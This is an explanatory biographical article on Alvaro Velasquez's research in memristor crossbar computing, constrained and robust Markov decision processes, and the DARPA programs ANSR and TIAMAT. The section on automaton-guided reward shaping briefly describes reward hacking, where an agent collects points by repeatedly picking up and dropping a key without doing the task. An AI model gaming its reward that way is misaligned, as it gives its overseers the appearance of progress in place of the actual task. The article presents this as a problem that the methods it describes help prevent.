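# Alvaro Velasquez: from the Air Force Research Laboratory to DARPA and the University of Colorado

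## Who is Alvaro Velasquez, and what was his training?

Alvaro Velasquez is a computer scientist whose work combines machine learning with mathematical logic. He earned a bachelor's degree (2014), a master's degree (2016) and a PhD (2018) in computer science at the University of Central Florida (UCF) in Orlando. He worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) from 2018 to 2022, and in August 2022 he became a program manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. There he took over one AI program, ANSR, and launched another, TIAMAT. He is an assistant professor at the University of Colorado Boulder. The degree dates come from the university. The dates of his government posts come mostly from short biographies, and the most complete is a career timeline by the trade publication ExecutiveBiz.

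### The fields and the employers

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying what a system must do and proving that it does it. Testing gives weaker assurance. A circuit with 40 on-off inputs has about a trillion input combinations, and simulating a million of them doesn't prove that the circuit handles the rest correctly. *Formal Verification Techniques and Reliability Methods for RRAM-based Computing-in-Memory* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual alternative. The engineer feeds the same inputs to the circuit and to a trusted reference version, adds a comparison that outputs 1 whenever the two disagree, and writes all of this as one logical formula. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, then either finds an input on which the two disagree or proves that none exists. The proof is reliable only if the reference version is correct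 and the model of the hardware is accurate.

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions by rewarding good outcomes over many trials. Researchers usually pose the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a) for each step. The learning algorithm searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of

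R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in that sum rules out a policy that earns a high average reward and occasionally does something disastrous, which is one reason to bring formal methods in.

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit symbols, rules or logic. A network might recognize a stop sign in a camera image, while a written rule requires the car to stop. Engineers can read the rule and prove things about it, which is much harder with a network's millions of numerical weights. In a talk abstract on Stony Brook University's page *Alvaro Velasquez, PHD*, Velasquez described the combination as a potential "third wave" of AI, following the second wave of deep learning. He saw particular promise in reinforcement learning and planning, where programs had beaten the world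 Go champion but still had trouble with limited data, robustness and trust. The abstract describes an agenda and includes no measurements.

AFRL's Information Directorate, in Rome, New York, does and funds research on computing and information processing for the Air Force. Some of that work was close to what Velasquez studied as a student. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2014) described research on brain-inspired computers that use memristors, a kind of resistor with a memory. A University of Massachusetts Amherst team later delivered a report to the directorate, *Memristor Crossbar Arrays for Analog and Neuromorphic Computing* (Air Force Research Laboratory, 2018).

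DARPA, by contrast, runs no laboratories of its own. Its program managers are technical officials who serve limited terms, usually a few years. Each one picks a problem, drafts the call for proposals, helps choose the university and company teams, and tracks their progress against set milestones.

### Student years

Before UCF, Velasquez attended Palm Beach State College, where, according to ExecutiveBiz, he earned an associate's degree between 2010 and 2012. At UCF he belonged to the Burnett Honors College and joined the lab of Sumit Kumar Jha, who supervised both his undergraduate honors thesis and his dissertation. His spring 2014 honors thesis won first place in the university's Outstanding Thesis Award in February 2015. According to UCF (2015), no student from the computer science division had placed first since 2008.

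ExecutiveBiz lists research internships for Velasquez at AFRL in 2014 and again from 2015 to 2017. UCF's *8 students score competitive NSF graduate research fellowships* supports the first date, mentioning a fellowship that took him to the laboratory for the summer of 2014. Only the ExecutiveBiz timeline supports the later dates, and a trade-press timeline is weak evidence for exact dates.

The same UCF article announced his Graduate Research Fellowship from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research. In 2015 the NSF chose 2,000 fellows from more than 16,000 applicants. The award paid $34,000 a year for three years, plus $12,000 to the university toward tuition and fees. Velasquez was the second member of Jha's lab to win one in five years. His stated research interests were computer architecture, its verification and new kinds of computing, and did not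 include AI. He hoped to become a college professor.

### Computing with stray currents

In an ordinary computer, moving data between memory and processor can use far more energy than the arithmetic. In a patent filed in 2018 for a three-dimensional memory design, Velasquez and Jha (2022) put the energy for one 32-bit multiplication at about 4 picojoules and for one access to main memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules. As a student, Velasquez looked for ways to compute inside the memory itself.

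UCF's repository lists the dissertation as *In-Memory Computing Using Formal Methods and Paths-Based Logic*, with Jha as adviser. Its main result is an automated way to design arithmetic circuits that sit inside a memory grid. Velasquez (2018) reported that the circuits needed as few operations per computation as the state of the art.

The grid, or crossbar, consists of parallel wires in one direction, a second set of wires across them, and a switchable resistor at each crossing. The early work used memristors, which the engineer Leon Chua predicted in 1971 and a team at HP Labs built in 2008. A memristor's resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it, and it keeps its setting when the power goes off. In the HP device, a film of thickness d has a well-conducting region of width w, and the resistance is

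R = (w/d) · R_on + (1 − w/d) · R_off

Voltage in one direction widens the region and turns the switch on; voltage in the other direction turns it off.

Crossbars have a well-known defect. When a circuit tries to read a switch that is off, current can detour through neighboring switches that are on, so that the reading comes out wrong. Engineers call these detours sneak paths and work hard to suppress them. Velasquez (2014), in *Computation of Boolean Formulas Using Sneak Paths in Crossbar Computing*, the honors thesis, used them to do the computing. The method first rewrites a formula so that "not" applies only to single variables, which is always possible. Fixed rules then assign each crossing a variable, a negated variable, or a permanent "on" or "off". For the formula "A and B" the rules give this grid:

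| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 3 (output) | off | on |
| Row 2 | on | B |
| Row 1 (input) | A | off |

To evaluate the formula, the machine turns switch A on if A is true and off if A is false, does the same for B, and applies a voltage to row 1. If both are true, current passes through switch A into column 1, through the permanent "on" into row 2, through switch B into column 2, and through the last "on" into row 3, where a sensor detects it. If only A is true, the current stops at row 2. If A is false, it never leaves row 1.

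"A or B" takes a larger, four-by-four grid, with separate routes to the top through A and B. The rules for "and" and "or" accept whole grids as parts, so they can build a formula of any length. Velasquez proved by induction on the structure of the formula that current reaches the top row if and only if the formula is true.

In his thesis, Velasquez tested the idea in circuit simulation, with resistances of 1,000 ohms for "on" and 10,000 for "off". One test was of the sum bit of a one-bit adder, which has three inputs and so eight possible input combinations. The output was between 1.14 and 1.36 volts for the four combinations where the correct answer was 1, and 0.35 or 0.36 volts for the four where it was 0. The two groups were clearly separated, though the circuit was very small. The idea also led to a US patent in April 2016, with Jha, D. E. Rodriguez and J. E. Van Nostrand as co-inventors.

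### How formal methods enter the design

The thesis's rules always work, but they waste space. They use six crossings for "A and B", which needs only two switches on a single column, with current sent in along A's row and detected on B's row. For the adder's sum bit, they use 16 rows and 18 columns, or 288 crossings.

Small designs are hard to find by hand. Velasquez and Jha (2015), in *Automated Synthesis Of Crossbars For Nanoscale Computing Using Formal Methods*, argued that the number of sneak paths in a crossbar easily overwhelms a human designer, and that hand-made crossbars had been too large for practical use. Trying every design is also impractical. Chakraborty, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Aware Flow-Based Computing on Memristor Crossbars With Applications to Edge Detection*, explain that a formula with v variables leaves 2v + 2 choices for each crossing (every variable,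 every negated variable, "on" and "off"), so a grid of l rows and n columns has (2v + 2)^(l × n) possible designs. With two variables, the small grid above has 6⁶, or 46,656. With 16 variables, an eight-by-eight grid has 34⁶⁴, or about 10⁹⁸. Chakraborty and colleagues give about 10⁷⁷ for that case, which corresponds to 16 choices per crossing instead of 34, but that is still too many to search exhaustively.

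The dissertation's answer was bounded model checking, a formal method that follows a system for a limited number of steps and translates everything that can happen in those steps into one logical formula. Jha and colleagues show how this works for checking a finished crossbar. Each wire gets a true-or-false variable for each step. Row i carries current at step t if some column j carried it at step t − 1 and the switch between them is on:

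Rᵢ(t) = OR over all j of [ mᵢⱼ AND Cⱼ(t − 1) ]

Here mᵢⱼ is true when the switch at row i and column j is on. A matching equation covers the columns, and the input row stays on throughout. In the "A and B" grid, current needs four steps to get from row 1 to row 3. A path that never visits the same wire twice cannot have more steps than the grid has wires, so limiting the steps to that number doesn't miss any connection.

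In design, the contents of the crossings become the unknowns. The solver searches for contents that make the output row carry current exactly when the target formula is true, for every combination of inputs. Any solution is a circuit that is guaranteed to be correct. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the grid is too small, and the designer tries a larger one.

The same scheme can handle manufacturing faults, because the designer can require the right answer despite them. In *Fault-Tolerant In-Memory Crossbar Computing Using Quantified Constraint Solving*, Velasquez and Jha (2015) generated arithmetic and logic circuits that compute correctly even when some switches are stuck open or closed and some wires are broken.

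These guarantees apply to ideal switches. Jha and colleagues point out that the "on" and "off" resistances vary in real devices, which narrows the margin between a true and a false reading. Researchers were still studying the approach in 2025, when Jha and colleagues' survey covered several competing ways to verify such crossbars on standard benchmark circuits.

The last part of the dissertation moved to a crossbar with more than one layer of switches. *In‐Memory Computing Using Paths‐Based Logic and Heterogeneous Components*, by Velasquez and Jha, gives one reason to leave the flat grid by establishing limits on what circuits can do when every component lets current flow both ways. The three-dimensional design adds diodes, which pass current in only one direction, and applies them to the standard problem of finding which points in a network can be reached from which others along one-way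 links. The full answer, called the transitive closure, matters for database queries and formal verification.

In the patented version, the switches store the network's links. Current enters on the wire for the starting point, passes from rows to columns through the first layer and back to rows through the second, then returns through external connections to repeat the path. Once current stops spreading to new wires, the wires carrying it correspond to the points that can be reached from the starting point. In the patent's four-point example, a voltage on the fourth wire produces current on the first and fourth, so the fourth point can reach the first and itself. Velasquez also described small changes that would adapt the design to XPoint, a layered memory that Intel had recently announced.

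### After the doctorate

By March 2019 Velasquez had a permanent post as a research scientist at AFRL. A notice from his old department credited him with 14 publications at international venues and reported that he had won one of the university's 30 Under 30 awards (UCF, 2019). University staff and earlier winners scored open nominations for the award, and a council of young alumni chose from them (UCF Alumni, 2019). Winners had to be 29 or younger and show a commitment to a lifelong relationship with the university, and that year's group also included nurses, attorneys and a Broadway performer. The award recognizes promising young graduates in general, so the NSF fellowship and the thesis prize are better evidence of how academics judged his research.

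## What did he research and oversee at the Air Force Research Laboratory?

Velasquez joined AFRL's Information Directorate as a research scientist in 2018 and later led the directorate's investments in machine intelligence. His own research shifted from circuits to decision-making, where his central question was how to make a system that learns or plans for itself meet a requirement stated in advance.

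### Overseeing machine intelligence research

According to a biography from his AFRL years on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, Velasquez managed and proposed research directions in AI and autonomous systems in his leadership role. He also handled "technology transitions", which turn research results into things the Air Force can use. He worked closely with universities and companies, much as a DARPA program manager does. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which pays for basic research, funded his own work.

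Underline calls his area a "sub-portfolio", while later biographies from Defence IQ and Stony Brook University call it a portfolio. None gives its budget, projects or the date he took charge, and those details do not appear to be public. ExecutiveBiz lists him as "Technical Lead" throughout 2018–2022, with visiting posts at UCF in 2020 and 2021 and at Colorado in 2021 and 2022.

AFRL's *Air Force Research Laboratory Overview* (2023) describes the directorate a year after he left, when it had 1,214 staff, including contractors. One of its goals was to use machine intelligence to increase the speed and scale of command and control (C2), the directing of military forces. "Neurosymbolic C2" was among the technical challenges at its partner research center in Rome. The overview doesn't connect any of this to Velasquez. An AFRL list of visiting researchers gives more direct evidence of his work.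 It names him as adviser to a student from Alabama A&M University on a 12-week project, "Verification-Guided Reinforcement Learning in Unknown Environments".

Several biographies also credit him with best paper and patent awards from AFRL, but don't name the winning works. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Alvaro Velasquez* page mentions three patents without giving their titles. One of his crossbar designs may have won the patent award, but no source states this.

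### Requirements on long-run behavior

A machine that is either working or broken can be modeled as a small Markov decision process (MDP). While the machine works, a controller chooses between two modes. The fast mode earns 1 per step and breaks the machine with probability 0.05. The slow mode earns 0.9 per step and breaks it with probability 0.01. A broken machine earns nothing and has a 0.5 chance of being repaired at each step. The chances of breakdown and repair are the MDP's transition probabilities. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

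Once the controller has a fixed policy, only chance remains, and the machine settles into a long-run pattern. In that pattern breakdowns balance repairs. If w is the share of time the machine works and p is the chance of a breakdown, then

w × p = (1 − w) × 0.5, so w = 0.5 / (0.5 + p)

The fast mode earns a higher average reward per step than the slow mode (0.909 versus 0.882), but it keeps the machine working less of the time (90.9% versus 98.0%). A controller that maximizes only average reward will choose the fast mode.

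Now suppose the owner insists that the machine work at least 95% of the time. The designer could add a penalty for breakdowns, but would have to guess how large to make it. Steady-state planning makes the requirement a constraint instead. For a set of states L, the designer sets a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the policy π must satisfy

l ≤ (sum over the states s in L of the long-run share of time that π spends in s) ≤ u

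Atia, Beckus and colleagues (2020), in *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*, solve such problems with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. George Atia is an electrical engineer at UCF, and Velasquez was one of the four authors. The unknowns are shares of time. For the machine, call them F (working in fast mode), S (working in slow mode) and B (broken). The program is then:

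- maximize F + 0.9S
- subject to 0.05F + 0.01S = 0.5B
- F + S + B = 1
- F + S ≥ 0.95

The solution is F = 0.3875, S = 0.5625 and B = 0.05. Under the resulting policy, the controller picks the fast mode with probability 0.3875/0.95, or about 41%, whenever the machine is working. The average reward is 0.894, and the machine works exactly 95% of the time. The best policy has to be random because the fast mode alone breaks the rule and the slow mode alone earns less reward.

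Researchers have used programs of this kind since 1960. They work well when every policy leads to a single set of states that the system keeps revisiting, a condition called unichain. Many systems are multichain, meaning that under some policies they can end up in one of several regions and never leave. The standard program can go wrong for these systems. In one example from Atia and colleagues, its solution assigns half of the system's long-run time to a state that the resulting policy never visits.

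Velasquez's 2019 method avoided the problem by looking for a policy under which every state remains reachable from every other, but often no such policy exists. Atia and colleagues give the example of an agent on three frozen islands that must fish and spend set shares of its time at logs and a canoe site. Once the agent crosses to one of the two smaller islands, it can't return to the large one, so the 2019 method finds no solution.

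They addressed this by restricting the search to policies that preserve the regions the system cannot leave. The strictest version requires the policy to use every available action in those regions with some probability. Looser versions let it avoid low-reward actions and so earn more reward. The researchers proved that, within these classes of policies, the policy's actual long-run shares match the ones the program computed, so the policy meets the requirement. However, a better policy may exist outside these classes.

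The shares are also averages over possible runs. If half of all runs end in region A and half in region B, the policy satisfies "spend 50% of the time in A", even though no single run splits its time that way. That may be acceptable for a fleet of aircraft, where a planner wants to limit the overall failure rate, but less so for a single spacecraft.

### Tasks written as automata

Velasquez used formal language theory to express order, as in "get the key, then open the door", which limits on time can't do. Formal language theory is the mathematical study of which sequences of symbols follow a set of rules. DARPA's podcast page *The model (and simulation) researcher* (2022) describes his research as combining this field with machine learning for sequential decisions.

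The basic tool is the automaton, a small diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. The key-and-door task has three stages: no key, has key, and done. Getting the key moves the automaton to the second stage, and opening the door then moves it to the third. Opening the door without the key leaves the automaton in the first stage.

An automaton also makes it possible to use ordinary MDP methods. In an MDP, the reward depends only on the current state and action, but an agent's position doesn't show whether it already has the key. If the planner tracks both the position and the automaton stage, it has all the information it needs.

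The reward still comes only at the end, so a learning agent may wander for a long time before it succeeds. Designers often add small rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. Badly chosen rewards can lead to reward hacking, where an agent collects points without doing the task, for instance by picking up and dropping the key repeatedly. Tying rewards to the automaton can prevent this, since the automaton has already changed state after the first pickup. *RLAF* (2025) includes a simple scheme of this kind that gives +1 for each completed subgoal and −0.1 for every other step.

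Velasquez, Bissey and colleagues (2021) let the bonuses change with experience in *Dynamic Automaton-Guided Reward Shaping for Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Monte Carlo tree search is a planning method that simulates many possible sequences of moves and spends more effort on the promising ones. Their version records how useful each automaton transition has been for reaching the goal and adjusts its bonus accordingly. They demonstrated that these records can also help with the same task in a new environment, because the records concern the task and not the map.

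In *Multi-Agent Tree Search with Dynamic Reward Shaping*, Velasquez, Bissey and colleagues extended the method to teams that cooperate and compete. In this version, a transition's value is proportional to how often it appeared in successful past runs. Suppose the door opens with either a key or a code. If 80 of 100 successful runs used the key and 20 used the code, getting the key has four times the value of learning the code.

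The updating was new, but *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (2021), first presented at a 2017 symposium, had already used automata to shape rewards for an existing planner. Shaping gives a weaker assurance than steady-state planning because it helps the search find good behavior but doesn't prove that the final policy completes the task.

In *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (2021), Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues combined automata with limits on the share of time an agent spends in certain states over the long run, and aimed for a guarantee. Omega-regular specifications describe endless behavior, such as "keep returning to the charging station". They wanted a policy without randomness, which must choose exactly one action in each state. Such yes-or-no choices require an integer linear program, which is generally much harder to solve than an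 ordinary linear program.

Other researchers have built on this work. *MULTIGAIN 2.0* (2023) is a software tool that handles reward, logic and steady-state constraints together, and *Steady-State Strategy Synthesis for Swarms of Autonomous Agents* (2025) extends steady-state planning to many agents.

### Planning for the worst case

The steady-state calculation above used exact breakdown probabilities, which engineers rarely have. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) deals with that uncertainty. Yue Wang and Shaofeng Zou were at the University at Buffalo, Atia was at UCF and Ashley Prater-Bennette was at AFRL. The paper continues Velasquez's AFRL research but isn't simply a product of the laboratory. It came out after he had moved to DARPA, lists him under the University of Colorado Boulder and acknowledges funding from the National Science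 Foundation.

The paper won a Distinguished Paper award at the 2023 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a major meeting in the field. AAAI lists 12 such papers for that year. The higher Outstanding Paper award went to a paper on inferring goals from behavior.

Wang and colleagues replace the single list of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set, which contains every list the designer considers possible. The goal is a policy π that does best when the probabilities turn out as badly as the set allows:

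maximize over π [ minimum over the uncertainty set of the long-run average reward of π ]

The minimum allows the probabilities to change from step to step, as long as they stay within the set.

Suppose the owner of the machine knows only that the fast mode fails with probability 0.05 to 0.10 and the slow mode with probability 0.01 to 0.02. Repair still succeeds with probability 0.5 per step. The formula for w gives these average rewards:

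| Mode | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5/0.55 = 0.909 | 0.5/0.60 = 0.833 |
| Slow | 0.9 × 0.5/0.51 = 0.882 | 0.9 × 0.5/0.52 = 0.865 |

The robust policy is to run slowly, because the slow mode does better in the worst case. Compared with the fast mode, it yields 0.027 less per step if the machine turns out to be reliable and 0.032 more if it doesn't.

### The link to discounted rewards

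Most earlier work on robust MDPs discounted later rewards by the factor γ. Discounting makes the mathematics easier, but it can favor policies that perform poorly over a long period. As γ approaches 1, later rewards count almost as much as early ones. Mathematicians already knew that (1 − γ) times the total discounted reward then approaches the long-run average for a fixed policy and fixed probabilities.

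This may not hold for the worst case over a whole set. For example, a machine might earn nothing while it warms up and a reward of 1 per step forever afterward, with a chance q at each step that the warm-up ends. For any q above zero, the long-run average is 1. But if q can be arbitrarily close to zero, then for every γ below 1 some value of q makes the warm-up so long that the discounted reward is almost nothing. The worst-case discounted value therefore stays at 0 however close γ gets to 1, even though the worst-case average is 1.

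Wang and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the uncertainty set is compact, which here means it includes its boundary, and every policy produces a unichain system under every set of probabilities in it. The warm-up example doesn't meet both conditions because its set leaves out q = 0, and adding that value would break the unichain condition. Under these conditions, the discounted values converge uniformly, so a single γ close enough to 1 gives a good approximation for every policy and every set of probabilities at once. Ambuj Tewari and Peter Bartlett had shown a similar result in 2007, but only for uncertainty sets made of intervals, where finitely many worst cases matter.

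They also proved that when γ is above some threshold, any fixed (nonrandom) policy that is best for the worst-case discounted reward is also best for the worst-case average reward. For the machine, the threshold is 5/6. With γ = 0.5, the worst-case discounted values, starting from a working machine and scaled by 1 − γ, are 0.938 for fast and 0.888 for slow, so a planner that looks only a short way ahead would run fast even in the worst case. With γ = 0.9, the values are 0.859 for fast and 0.871 for slow, so slow is better.

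### Two algorithms

The limit suggests an algorithm. It starts with a value V of zero for every state and updates the values repeatedly, with γ rising from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on toward 1. Each update is

new V(s) = maximum over actions a of [ (1 − γ) × R(s, a) + γ × (lowest expected V of the next state) ]

"Lowest" here means the lowest across all the transition probabilities that the set allows for that state and action. For the machine, the fast mode scores higher in the first two updates. In the third, fast scores 0.690 and slow scores 0.693, so the choice switches to slow. Wang and colleagues proved that the values converge to the best worst-case average reward.

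Their other algorithm, robust relative value iteration, does without discounting. It looks for a number g and relative values V that satisfy

V(s) + g = maximum over actions a of [ R(s, a) + (lowest expected V of the next state) ]

Here g is the average reward, and V measures how much better it is to start in one state than in another. After each update the algorithm subtracts the value of one reference state from all the others, because otherwise the values could grow without limit and may never settle. The equation can have many solutions, but the paper proves that every one of them gives the correct g and a best policy, and that the algorithm converges to a solution if the system also doesn't cycle with a fixed period.

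For the machine, setting V(broken) = 0 gives g = 0.865 and V(working) = 1.73. In the worst case, the fast mode adds 0.08 to the chance of a breakdown, and each breakdown reduces the value by 1.73. The added risk therefore reduces the expected value by about 0.138 per step, which outweighs the fast mode's extra reward of 0.1.

Wang and colleagues tested both algorithms on randomly generated problems with 20 states and three kinds of uncertainty set. In one, the system followed the expected probabilities 60% of the time and could move to any state in the remaining 40%. The robust policies had higher worst-case rewards than policies from ordinary planning. Wang and colleagues scored each policy by its worst case within the same uncertainty set, so the results support the mathematics but don't show how well such policies work on real equipment.

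### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the real system lies inside the uncertainty set. Suppose the slow mode fails with probability 0.08, perhaps because a part wears out at low speed. It then earns 0.776 per step, below the guaranteed minimum of 0.865. If the fast mode fails with probability 0.10, it earns 0.833 and would have been the better choice. The proof does not show how to choose the set. A wider set is more likely to contain the real system, but it leads to more cautious policies.

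The method lets the worst case vary independently for each state and action. If the same fault affects several parts of a system in related ways, the set of possible transition probabilities may include combinations that can't occur, and the policy will then be more cautious than necessary. The method accounts for uncertainty only in the transition probabilities, so the rewards must accurately describe what the owner wants.

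Later research has relaxed some of the other assumptions. The algorithms need an explicit description of the uncertainty set, and the same five authors followed up with *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, for cases where the learner has only samples from a simulator. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) cites both papers and studies when equations like the one for g and V identify the best policy. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses the harder case of systems like the frozen islands, which the unichain condition excludes.

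## What did he run at DARPA?

Velasquez joined DARPA's Information Innovation Office (I2O) in August 2022, according to Defence IQ's event biography, *Dr Alvaro Velasquez*. He ran two programs there. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) funds neurosymbolic AI that comes with evidence that it is safe. Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies (TIAMAT) funds ways to train robots and vehicles in crude simulations and get them working in the real world quickly, perhaps within a day.

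He described both on DARPA's podcast in November 2022. In its summary of the episode, DARPA called him a self-described "researcher at heart" who came to manage ANSR by luck. His idea for a next project was to use neurosymbolic methods to transfer knowledge, so that the military could more quickly use machine learning in its modeling and simulation. DARPA announced TIAMAT eleven months later.

### Who started ANSR

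Sandeep Neema was the program manager of ANSR when DARPA launched it in June 2022 (DARPA, 2022). The call for proposals, dated June 1, contained the hypothesis, the test mission and the numerical targets. Proposals were due on July 26, before Velasquez arrived. The program was therefore designed under Neema, and Velasquez's role was to run it. He was its manager by the end of 2022 and still was when DARPA announced the teams in September 2023. Public documents don't show which of the two chose the teams.

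### The problem and the proposed solution

DARPA's call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), explains why the agency was unhappy with both established ways of building autonomous systems. Machine learning handles images and other messy sensor data well, but a trained network may fail in situations unlike its training data, and engineers can't easily see why. If they find a fault, they can do little except retrain the network, which may not remove it. Rules and physical equations allow proofs, but nobody can write enough of them. DARPA's example was Cyc, a knowledge base with tens of millions of rules that still falls short on many real-world tasks.

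An earlier DARPA program, Assured Autonomy, had produced monitors that detect when a network is in unfamiliar conditions and switch the machine to a safe fallback. This helps prevent accidents, but a drone that keeps switching to its fallback may never finish its mission. With ANSR, DARPA wanted the learning component itself to fail less often.

DARPA suspected that many of the failures occurred because networks can't draw on background knowledge and because they treat each input as unrelated to the others. Suppose a drone's camera network reports a truck at a crossroads and, one second later, a truck 300 meters away. A network that handles each image separately accepts both reports. A program with a road map and a top speed for trucks can work out that either there are two trucks or one report is wrong. The system can then examine the images again.

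DARPA sketched a training method that builds this kind of exchange into learning. An ordinary training step adjusts the network to fit the data. A search then looks for a symbolic description, a combination of known building blocks such as equations or short programs, that reproduces the same data. The method scores the network and the description together and repeats both steps until the description stops changing. Engineers can read the final description and check it against a specification. DARPA offered this method as an example and let the teams propose other designs.

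Some early evidence supported the idea. In a 2020 study that DARPA cited, a reinforcement learning system expressed its policies as small programs that researchers could verify, and it avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. In another, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of the positions of objects in a scene, with accuracy 30–40% above the baseline in several cases. Both studies covered much narrower tasks than the mission DARPA had in mind.

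### The test mission

That mission is surveillance of a dense city. Normally a soldier steers the drone and interprets its video. In ANSR's version, the soldier only marks an area. The drone decides where to fly, works out who is friendly, hostile or neutral, and builds a shared map of the situation, which the military calls a common operating picture. DARPA also planned for the drone to carry an "effects payload", which could mean weapons or measures such as jamming. A human supervisor would control the payload's use, but DARPA still wanted strong guarantees that a drone carrying it would avoid collisions.

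DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names the teams for the program's four technical areas:

| Area | Task | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Build systems that combine learning and reasoning | UCLA, UCF, SRI International, Monash, Carnegie Mellon, Vanderbilt, UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace |
| Assurance | Prove what can be proved and estimate the remaining risk | SRI International, Vanderbilt, UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace |
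| Platforms | Provide the simulator, the drone and the test problems | Systems & Technology Research (STR) |
| Evaluation | Try to break the systems and measure the results | Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory |

DARPA asked the assurance teams to work out the conditions under which they could prove that a drone was safe. They might prove, for instance, that a drone stays at least ten meters from buildings in winds of up to 8 meters per second, but they would have to estimate the risk in stronger winds. If they reduced the required distance to five meters, the proof might extend to stronger winds, and DARPA wanted methods for weighing such trade-offs.

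The plan covered 48 months. In the first 18, the teams would work on parts of the mission separately, in simulations. Those working on flight could assume perfect perception, and those working on perception could assume that a human was steering safely. The teams would combine the parts over the next 15 months and fly the mission live at a military site in the last 15. The program would end around January 2027, based on the January 2023 start date that DARPA gave for budgeting.

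### ANSR's targets and results

DARPA wanted a tenfold improvement over existing systems and a performance drop of less than 5% when evaluators changed the scenario, for example by altering how vehicles moved. It put existing accuracy at about 60% for recognizing objects and at 30–40% or less for recognizing activities. Since 60% accuracy can't rise tenfold, the target for object recognition makes sense only as a cut in errors from 40% to 4%.

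DARPA does not appear to have published scores against either target, but there is evidence that testing began. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024) describes HAMERITT, a simulator that STR and Microsoft built for the program. Teams used it to train and test their systems for an interim evaluation in Phase 1. In its scenarios, a single drone searched a city in conditions that included snow, fog and wind, which is much less demanding than a live mission with the full set of tasks.

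According to SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)*, the research institute, one of the program's teams, received $5.4 million and is developing TrinityNS, which combines large pretrained models with logic programming.

Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) cites DARPA's budget book for ANSR's funding: $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026, or about $46.6 million in total. Vincent Carchidi, the firm's analyst, attributed the 2026 drop to a budget reorganization and said the program's approaching end was probably also a factor. The figures can't show whether the live exercise took place.

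In 2022 DARPA called the industry's move toward ever larger models unsustainable and a poor fit for military users with little data and computing power. Companies kept building larger models, and the Defense Department became a customer. In mid-2025 it gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, more than four times ANSR's total funding, and awarded equivalent contracts to Anthropic, Google and xAI. A separate argument for ANSR, that safety-critical systems need proof, doesn't depend on whether scaling continues.

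### The idea behind TIAMAT

Engineers train many autonomous machines in simulation because training in the real world is expensive. The machines often do worse once they leave the simulator, a loss of performance called the sim-to-real gap. *From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the technical case for TIAMAT. Velasquez wrote it with three researchers from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The paper divides the gap into perception, planning and control. A vision system may misread a road sign because its color differs from the simulated one. A planner may fail to find another route around an unexpected barrier. A four-legged robot that runs smoothly in simulation may lose its balance in mud.

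The usual remedy is a more realistic simulator. In the program announcement, DARPA's *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* (2023), Velasquez objected that a system trained this way "overfits to the dynamics of the simulation", meaning that it learns the simulator's peculiarities. Braking gives a simple example. A car moving at speed v needs a distance of

v² / (2μg)

to stop, where μ measures the grip of the tires and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 meters per second with μ = 0.8, the distance is about 26 meters. If the simulator always uses that value, the system can succeed by memorizing when to brake. On a wet road with μ = 0.5, the car needs 41 meters, and the memorized rule leads to a crash.

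Domain randomization, a common fix, varies quantities such as μ during training. Noorani and colleagues argue that it and similar methods typically assume a small gap between simulation and reality. TIAMAT's hypothesis is that a system will transfer better if it trains in many crude simulators that differ widely in appearance and physics but share meaning.

They call the shared elements semantic anchors. A door might be a colored square in a grid world and a textured panel in a simulated house, but in both it leads to what is behind it. A robot that has learned to reach the next room through a door can keep that plan in a new building and only has to learn what the doors there look like. Traffic laws, logical formulas and ordinary language can also serve as anchors.

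The automata from Velasquez's earlier research can too. Noorani and colleagues cite his 2021 paper on reward shaping and a later one that used automata to transfer learning between grid worlds.

Crude simulators are also fast, while training in realistic ones can take months or years. The Air Force plans its operations in a 24-hour cycle, and DARPA hoped to cut the time needed for the transfer to one day.

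TIAMAT also uses real-world experience to improve the simulators, a step Noorani and colleagues call refinement. If a robot gets stuck in mud that no simulator contained, the team adds soft ground to the simulations and retrains the robot. Engineers don't have to model everything in detail beforehand because they can improve the crude models where experience has shown them to be wrong.

### The case for realistic simulation

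Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic simulation has helped autonomous systems advance and that existing methods perform very well on specific tasks. Some tasks depend on details that crude simulators leave out. A grid world can teach a robot to look for a cup in the kitchen, but it can't teach a car to brake because it has no friction. Shared meaning is most clearly useful for planning, and less clearly for controlling wheels and legs. DARPA itself required "high-fidelity dynamics" in the simulators for ANSR.

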